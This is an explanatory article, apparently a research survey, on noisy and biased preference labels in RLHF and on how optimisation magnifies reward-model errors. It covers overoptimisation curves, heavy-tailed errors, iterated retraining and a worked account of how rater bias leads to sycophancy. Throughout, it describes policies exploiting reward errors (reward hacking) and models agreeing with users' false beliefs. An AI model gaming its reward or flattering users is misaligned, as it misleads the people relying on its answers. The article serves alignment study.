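Flipping labels did far more damage when the flips fell on pairs with small reward margins than when they were spread evenly. Wu flipped the 30% of training pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate run, the 30% with the largest. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, close to the 44% it reached when half the labels were flipped at random. Flipping the largest-margin pairs left the signal largely intact and changed the order of 23% of test pairs.

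Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what the reward model learns. This is true of correct labels, because the loss hardly changes once the model scores the preferred response far above the other. But a reversed label on a clear pair also has a large effect on the loss, so the explanation seems incomplete. The test is also harsher than real life, because Wu reversed every close call, while raters who can't tell two answers apart get about half of them wrong.

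These figures have other limitations. The reward models were small compared with commercial ones, which typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips. Wu used only one dataset and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. The clean model is called clean only because Wu added no flips to its labels. Wu reports that HH-RLHF's own researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time.

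### Raters who do not notice a swap

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of these choices, Wu showed the rater the answer they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. Raters noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One rater had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. After the swap, the rater praised the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

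The 91% is not an error rate, because the swap came after the rater's original choice had been recorded. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the rater's reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and paid little attention to the page. In 21%, the reasons matched the substitute, and most of the rest were too vague to assign to either answer. Professional rating tools also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

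The experiment suggests that many raters hold their choices weakly, so they may choose differently on another day. The same raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs.

Language models have a similar weakness when they act as raters. Wu told fifteen models, all released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, but the worst accepted it in 33%. Some relied on rereading their own written reasons to notice the error. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost never accepted the false claim. Models gave way much more often when the user simply argued for the other answer than when the user misreported their choice. The median model gave way to such arguments 91.4% of the time.

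### Errors that raters share

A systematic error can be serious even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose the worse answer is the longer one in 20% of pairs, and raters get 70% of those pairs wrong but make no other mistakes. Only 14% of all labels are wrong, fewer than in the random-flip example with ε = 0.2. But more than half of the labels for those pairs are wrong, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer there.

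*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability that a label is wrong vary from example to example. Where that probability is high, wrong labels dominate training, regardless of the average error rate across the dataset.

Taking a majority vote among several raters makes labels more accurate when the errors are random flips, but it does not help against a bias the raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the longer one. A majority of five raters will pick it 68% of the time. A reward model trained on single labels would score the longer answer 0.41 points higher, and training on majority votes would raise this gap to 0.77.

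Bias can also come from the state raters are in when they label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress or distressing work may change what raters prefer. These changes average out like other noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if they last and push many judgements in the same direction. If rested raters prefer a measured answer 70% of the time and strained raters 20% of the time, it will win only 45% of comparisons in a dataset drawn equally from both groups.

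Those percentages are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose rater-state bias as a hypothesis and plan how to test it, but they don't claim to have measured it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers. The idea is plausible where the same people do both jobs, but it is not yet a known cause of any model's behaviour.

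Evidence suggests that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had only added balanced noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less. However, they may also hold different values from the other raters, so removing them may discard opinions along with errors.

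### How many labels are wrong?

Pan and colleagues' estimates of the share of suspect labels range from 1.44% in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. They estimate 38.97% for HH-RLHF, 6.09% for UltraFeedback and 3.58% for HelpSteer.

Pan and colleagues got these results by using Cleanlab, not by having people recheck labels. Cleanlab is a program that compares labels with a classifier's predictions and flags the ones that look inconsistent. A flag can mean that either the label or the classifier is wrong.

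The format of the labels probably explains much of the difference. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice Wu's number of training pairs, so they apparently treated each response as a separate example, labeled good if the rater chose it and bad if not. But the same mediocre answer can be chosen over a terrible one and rejected for an excellent one. A classifier given only the mediocre answer has no information about the alternative, so it will contradict many correct labels. The three datasets with low estimates include ratings of individual responses, which avoid this problem.

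Wu's clean DeBERTa model predicted about 67% of held-out labels, which is another reason to doubt that chance flipped 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. If chance had flipped that many, no model could predict more than 61%, because even a perfect judge would disagree with the flipped labels. Either fewer labels are wrong, or many of the wrong ones follow a pattern that a model can learn, which would make them systematic errors.

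*Elephant in the Room* (2024) audited HH-RLHF differently. GPT-4 relabelled each pair four times, and the researchers classed a pair as "vague" if the labels split two against two. This method finds pairs that GPT-4 labels inconsistently, but these may be close calls whose original labels are reasonable.

Disagreement between people is also a poor measure of error. Two raters who each get about a quarter of labels wrong, independently, will agree about 63% of the time, the rate Wu reports for HH-RLHF. Two raters who make no mistakes will agree just as often if opinion on every pair is divided about 75 to 25. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore reserves the term "annotation error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons. Better training or clearer instructions can often prevent these errors, but differences of opinion remain even when every rater is careful.

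Most disagreements seem to be of this second sort. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and found that more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For instance, raters disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. Errors in the answers, which raters might miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

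When raters honestly disagree, their labels can produce a misleading reward model even if none of the labels is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted similar score gaps whether or not the raters had agreed, even when training included every individual judgement instead of only the majority's. A policy trained on those scores would learn to favour one side of a split as if everyone had agreed.

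Sometimes the disagreement is about values. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, below chance. A developer who cared mainly about safety might consider many of these labels wrong, while another might consider them correct.

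UltraFeedback also contained plain mistakes. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports that the company, which makes data-labelling tools, found answers with a very high overall score, usually the maximum of 10, but a highly negative written critique. Argilla reported the bug to the dataset's maintainers and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples, in a dataset with about 64,000 prompts. These errors all gave bad answers high scores, so they were not random flips.

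While work on a fix for this bug continued, Argilla stopped using the overall scores and ranked the answers by their average ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The new scoring rule changed the preferred answer in about 50% of cases, most of which the bug cannot have affected. Wu conflates this change with the bug fix in writing that correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

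In December 2023, Argilla released Notus, a model trained on the new labels. It differed from an earlier model, Zephyr, only in its preference data. Notus had a win rate of 91.42% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 90.60% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Replacing half of the preferred answers barely changed either result, perhaps because the two answers in many of the changed pairs were about equally good, or because the benchmarks were too coarse to detect the difference.

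## How optimisation magnifies errors in the reward

A reward model trained on imperfect labels overrates some responses and underrates others. These errors may be small or rare in a random sample of responses, but optimisation favours responses with high scores, including some that score highly because the reward model overrates them. As optimisation pressure increases, overrated responses can make up a growing share of what the policy produces.

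### The selection effect

Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. If several companies each bid what they think an oil field is worth, the winner will usually be one that overestimated the field's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to best-of-N, where the reward model estimates the value of each response and the highest-scoring one is selected.

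Suppose the true reward r of the starting policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score is r̂ = r + e, where e is an independent error with the same distribution. Because r and e have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. A response with a score of 4 therefore has an expected true reward of 2 and an expected error of 2, even though the error averages zero across all responses.

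For other variances, the expected true reward of a response with score r̂ is

r̂ × Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)).

If the errors have three times the variance of the true rewards, only a quarter of any score is real.

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, the winner in best-of-100 has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8. A perfect reward model would pick a response with an average true reward of 2.5. At N = 10,000 the score is 5.4 and the true reward 2.7, against 3.9 for a perfect model. The errors therefore reduce the possible gain by about 30%, and the score is about twice the true reward. True reward still keeps rising with N in this case, though by less than the score does.

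*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the formula and calls the effect regressional Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A reward that is right 99.9% of the time

Errors do more harm when they are rare, large and attached to bad responses. Suppose true rewards again follow the standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores every response exactly except for one in a thousand, which is worthless (true reward 0) but gets a score of 10. Almost no ordinary response scores above 4, so a worthless response is selected whenever the N candidates include one.

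| N | Chance of a worthless response among the N | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | about 0 |

True reward peaks at a little under 2.3 when N is about 130. By N = 10,000 it has fallen to 0, the same as the average response from the starting policy. Observed reward rises throughout.

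The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because accuracy on typical responses is weak evidence about the few responses that win when N is large. On random pairs of responses, this reward model picks the better one about 99.9% of the time, far more often than the InstructGPT reward models agreed with their raters.

Training with a KL penalty does even worse in this example, because the exponential solution is sensitive to the size of the error. With β = 1, the worthless responses grow from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 93%, and the average true reward is 0.07. Even the best β, about 1.8, gives a true reward of only about 0.45. Best-of-N, by contrast, would give the same results even if the worthless responses scored 1,000.

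*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* distinguishes four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The last could happen if one response in ten was slick but worse than average and scored 3, while one in a thousand was excellent and scored 5. Best-of-N sampling would then mostly select slick responses at a moderate N and excellent ones at a large N. The shape of the curve depends on which responses the reward overrates, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that imperfection alone does not determine it.

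### The measured curves

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Measuring true reward at many levels of optimisation would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each, and scored the results with the gold model.

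In almost every setting the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b, which the paper writes as α and β, depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and b measures how strongly it declines later. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

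Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from a theory, and they say the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

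However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, but they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

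Independent normal errors cannot explain why true reward falls, since they only make it rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which the policy starts producing kinds of text for which the score no longer predicts quality. For example, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores will keep doing so after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

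Results for individual questions vary a lot around the averages. One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the small reward model and 0.48 from the gold model. With N = 100, the winner was a description of a tornado, which got 0.90 from the small model and −0.34 from the gold model. With N = 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55.

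The gold model is also from the same family as the reward models trained on its labels, so its errors may be more like theirs than a person's would be. The labels were correct by definition, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. The curves therefore show what happens when a reward model learns imperfectly from a consistent judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

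Later work has found the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, standard best-of-N improves and then gets worse as N grows.

### How far a limited number of labels can go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. In their model, the average gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

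σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where

- σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses,
- K is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from the starting policy, in nats,
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and
- p is the probability that any given response is a possible answer to a given prompt.

The model treats all possible responses as one large collection, and a random fraction p of them is relevant to each prompt. If p is large, comparisons made for one prompt are often useful for another, so p in effect measures how well the labels generalise. The true rewards of the responses are independent draws from a normal distribution.

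The proof finds two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, so the rewards it gets follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality then limits how much the average can rise if the policy moves by K nats. For any positive number t, the gain is at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

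The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy could know the exact reward of every relevant response in the data and pick the highest. The expected maximum of k normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log k). Replacing k with 1 + 2pM gives the second limit, where the extra 1 covers the option of an average response.

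Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit only slowly. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, so the gain cannot exceed 3.9σ. A KL budget above 7.6 nats does not raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to about 4.5σ.

Too little data is enough to make a reward model exploitable, even if every label is correct. Aouad and colleagues prove the same limit for labels that always favour the better response and for labels with Bradley–Terry noise. In both cases, beyond some point, further optimisation no longer increases the policy's true reward, while observed reward may keep rising.

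The theory predicts that true reward levels off under excess optimisation pressure but does not fall. It assumes an ideal reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given all the labels. If the labels provide no information about a response, the model gives it an average score, so optimisation does not favour it, and the policy's expected true reward always equals its expected observed reward. Real reward models extrapolate beyond their data, which can make true reward fall instead of levelling off.

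To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model with 70 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

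For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Returns to data clearly diminish very quickly. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, since log M itself explained 99.0%. But with the two larger models and correct labels, the √(log M) curve predicted significantly better than log M.

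The researchers repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which were wrong. The same pattern appeared, though the fit was slightly worse, and for the smallest model log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). These labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of the wrong ones would have been on pairs of responses of similar quality. We can therefore learn little from this test about labels that are wrong in the same direction each time.

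The experiments mainly test the dependence on M at the best N, which a developer without a gold model would not know. They also use best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy. However, the formula fitted well even though the gold rewards were not normally distributed, so it does not seem to depend closely on the assumption of normality.

More labels of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited training data, because training moves the policy away from the responses that the labels cover. A reward model that cannot be accurate everywhere will tend to be most accurate on the kinds of responses it has the most data for, which are those an earlier version of the policy produced.

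### Heavy tails and light tails

In the example with the worthless responses, no error was larger than 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when errors can be arbitrarily large. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error exceeding x shrinks as x grows. A tail is heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and light otherwise. For example, wealth has a heavy tail, with some people many thousands of times richer than average, while human height has a light tail, with nobody ten times as tall as average.

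Suppose scores have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/x³ that a response scores above x. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produced such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved exactly like the starting policy, would raise its average score by more than 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it used responses that score above a million instead, it would need to produce them only once in 100,000 times to gain the same amount, and the KL divergence would be about 0.0003 nats. By using ever rarer and higher-scoring responses, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence.

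With a light tail, a policy cannot reduce its KL divergence by producing higher scores less often, because the probability of a score falls too quickly as the score rises. If the probability of scoring above x is e^(−x) before optimisation, raising the probability of scoring above 1,000 to 1% takes about 10 nats, and so does raising the probability of scoring above a million to 1 in 100,000.

If error rather than quality causes the heavy tail, and true reward has a light tail, average true reward hardly changes because the policy still behaves like the starting policy almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which observed reward grows without limit while true reward stays at or below roughly its starting level. A KL penalty cannot rule this out because the policy barely diverges from the starting policy.

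*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing the KL divergence penalty with a Rényi divergence, held to any fixed limit, keeps the increase in observed reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The form of Rényi divergence it uses gives more weight than KL divergence does to large increases in the probability of rare responses.

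Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty subtracted from the reward is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They worry more about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy may then gain more reward by making its rare high-scoring responses more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones.

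Light-tailed errors allow a much better result if they are also independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise true reward to any level. Some of the optimisation pressure still selects for errors, but enough selects for quality to keep raising true reward.

A change to the earlier example shows why it matters whether errors are independent of quality. Suppose one response in a thousand gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality. True reward under best-of-N still drops, to about 0.9 at N = 3,000, but then recovers to about 1.5 at N = 10,000 and 2.5 at N = 100,000, because larger samples contain more overrated responses and best-of-N selects the best of them. The original example had no recovery because all the overrated responses were equally worthless.

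Errors that average zero at every level of true reward can still limit how far optimisation raises it, if they are not independent of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards follow the standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses exactly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds a normal error with a variance of 4 to the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses with true rewards between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward tends to 0 under extreme selection. By my calculation it should tend to 1, because the better responses in this range need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but in either case it stops growing.

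Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous.

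Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model, for a gain in average score of less than 0.03. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a small divergence produced an enormous gain.

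The tests measured the tail of the whole score, and the tail of the error could be different, although Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely. Tens of thousands of samples are too few to detect what happens once in a billion responses, and the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The most important limitation is that the tests did not check whether errors are independent of true reward.

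Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward are not both light-tailed and independent. If they were, the fall that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. One explanation is that text that earns undeserved points also tends to be bad. Another is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the two open ones. I think the first is more likely to apply widely, since a learned preference for length or confident phrasing can produce bad answers without any extreme scores.

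### Do errors build up over repeated rounds?

Retraining the reward model on new judgements could correct errors as optimisation exposes them, or it could replace each set of errors with another.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

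Overoptimisation diminished from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, methods that restarted from the original policy kept the gold score positive even at that distance. The gap between the gold score and the reward model's own score also narrowed. For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

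The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far. Part of this advantage must come from more data, since by the fourth round the reward model had four times as many labels. But more data can't explain all of the improvement, because reward models trained only on the latest labels, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Labels on the policy's current responses seem to be useful in themselves.

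The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. Returning to the original fine-tuned model every time was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its responses had become less varied, which left less for further training to select from.

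Gao and colleagues predicted diminishing returns of this kind in 2022. If their constants stay the same from round to round and the distances d add up, splitting a distance into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The constant a does not change in this prediction, so more rounds would reduce the decline at high pressure but not the ordinary selection of noise.

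*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from a commercial product. It describes 15 successive versions of Meta's models for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase user engagement, which it measured by giving different versions to different users. For most versions, the reward model trained on user conversations rated the new version's responses above the old one's 50–65% of the time. For version 12 this figure rose to 70.7%, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%.

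Meta concluded that version 12 had overfitted its reward model, and capped the win rate for later versions at 65%. Engagement improved again in versions 13 to 15. But Meta also changed its annotator instructions and training data mix, partly because version 12 used too many emojis, so new labels may not fully explain the recovery. Engagement is also the true reward only in the sense that Meta chose it as the goal, and users might judge conversations differently.

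Retraining a reward model can also make its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, and data from the resulting responses reinforce those errors. In a small simulation, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where true reward formed a single sharp peak. The researchers kept retraining the reward model, a small neural network, on the last 50 points, with the correct value for each. The policy moved towards the peak at first but then drifted away.

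This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one helped substantially. The short memory may also have contributed, because a model trained only on recent points can lose what it learned elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old labels. The two papers are therefore compatible, since new correct labels help if the reward model has the capacity to learn from them.

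Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 rounds with a language model of 1 billion parameters, comparing standard training with a version that accounts for how the policy's responses will change the reward model. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, another language model judged the modified version's answers better in 63% of the cases where it had a preference. That version used the labelling model's judgements when selecting responses for training. A version without them won 55%. These results show that standard retraining left room for improvement, but they don't show that it made the policy worse than it was at the start.

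Errors are more likely to accumulate when the labels don't come from an independent source. *CREAM* (2024) studies language models that judge their own responses and then train on those judgements. These models tend to be overconfident in their judgements, and unreliable data build up over successive rounds of training, especially with smaller models of around 7 billion parameters.

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so every round gave correct information about the policy's latest mistakes. Human raters can provide this only for mistakes they notice, so a bias they all share would persist through every round.

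## From a shared human bias to a model's behaviour: sycophancy

Raters may share a bias towards responses that go along with the user. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias from preference labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user states in the prompt or implies, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. Agreeing with a true belief doesn't count, and neither does a wrong answer to a neutral question. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include flattery and uncritical emotional support.

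### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

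More recent evidence suggests that the bias is weak and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

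Much of this preference was harmless, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters prefer agreement or disagreement can depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

### From labels to reward

Shapira and colleagues measure the bias separately for each prompt. Take every pair made up of one agreeing response, a, and one correcting response, c, weighted by how often the starting policy produces them. The bias statistic is the average log-odds by which raters prefer the agreeing response:

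B = average of log[P(a preferred to c) / P(c preferred to a)].

The log-odds are 0 if raters are evenly split, 0.41 if 60% of them prefer agreement, and −0.41 if 40% do.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two scores. Suppose the preference model is well specified, meaning that some set of scores reproduces the raters' preference rates exactly. A flexible enough reward model with unlimited data will then learn those scores, and

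B = average r̂(a) − average r̂(c).

B therefore equals the reward gap between agreement and correction. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, don't affect B.

If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, B and the reward gap can have different signs. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is still positive if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

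Checking whether most raters prefer agreement is not a reliable substitute for calculating B, which can be negative even when they do. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Random flips could reverse this result because they shrink large log-odds more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, B would be about +0.08.

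Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority is, but with a large majority it happens only if raters react implausibly strongly against a few responses. If every agreeing response wins at least 1% of its comparisons, B must be positive once raters prefer agreement more than about 62% of the time. So a clear majority is a better guide in practice than the theorem might suggest.

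### From reward to behaviour

The next step applies to any behaviour, not only sycophancy. For a given prompt, let g(y) be 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Let w(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β), the weight that the exponential solution gives to each response. Writing E₀ for an average over the starting policy's responses, the share of responses that show the behaviour after training is

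E₀[g·w] / E₀[w].

Before training the share was E₀[g]. Subtracting this gives the change:

(E₀[g·w] − E₀[g]·E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w].

The numerator is the covariance of g and the exponential weight w under the starting policy. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that responses that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights.

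If a share p of the starting policy's responses agree with the user's false belief and the rest correct it, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / E₀[w],

where w₁ is the average weight of an agreeing response and w₀ that of a correcting one. When β is large, w is close to 1 + r̂/β, so the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the reward gap. For weak optimisation, then, the sign of B determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

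If a prompt has only two kinds of response and 60% of raters prefer the kind that agrees with the user, the reward gap is log 1.5, or 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the share of responses that agree after training.

| Share that agreed before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
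| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

In the top row, a 60–40 split among raters turns a model that usually corrects the user into one that almost always agrees. This could happen even if every rater honestly reported which response they preferred.

The lower rows show why a confident policy barely changes. If the policy almost always corrects the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so there is little agreement for training to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates amplification, which is true at moderate optimisation pressure. At β = 0.1, however, even a policy that initially agreed only 1% of the time ends up agreeing in more than a third of its responses.

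Under strong optimisation, the type of response with the higher average reward can become less common. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 5. Corrections average only 0.5, and with β = 5 agreement becomes more common. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, the excellent corrections are weighted so heavily that agreement becomes less common. Conversely, if a few sycophantic responses score extremely well, sycophancy can become more common despite a lower average reward.

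Best-of-N has a similar formula:

change = N · Cov₀(g, q^(N − 1)),

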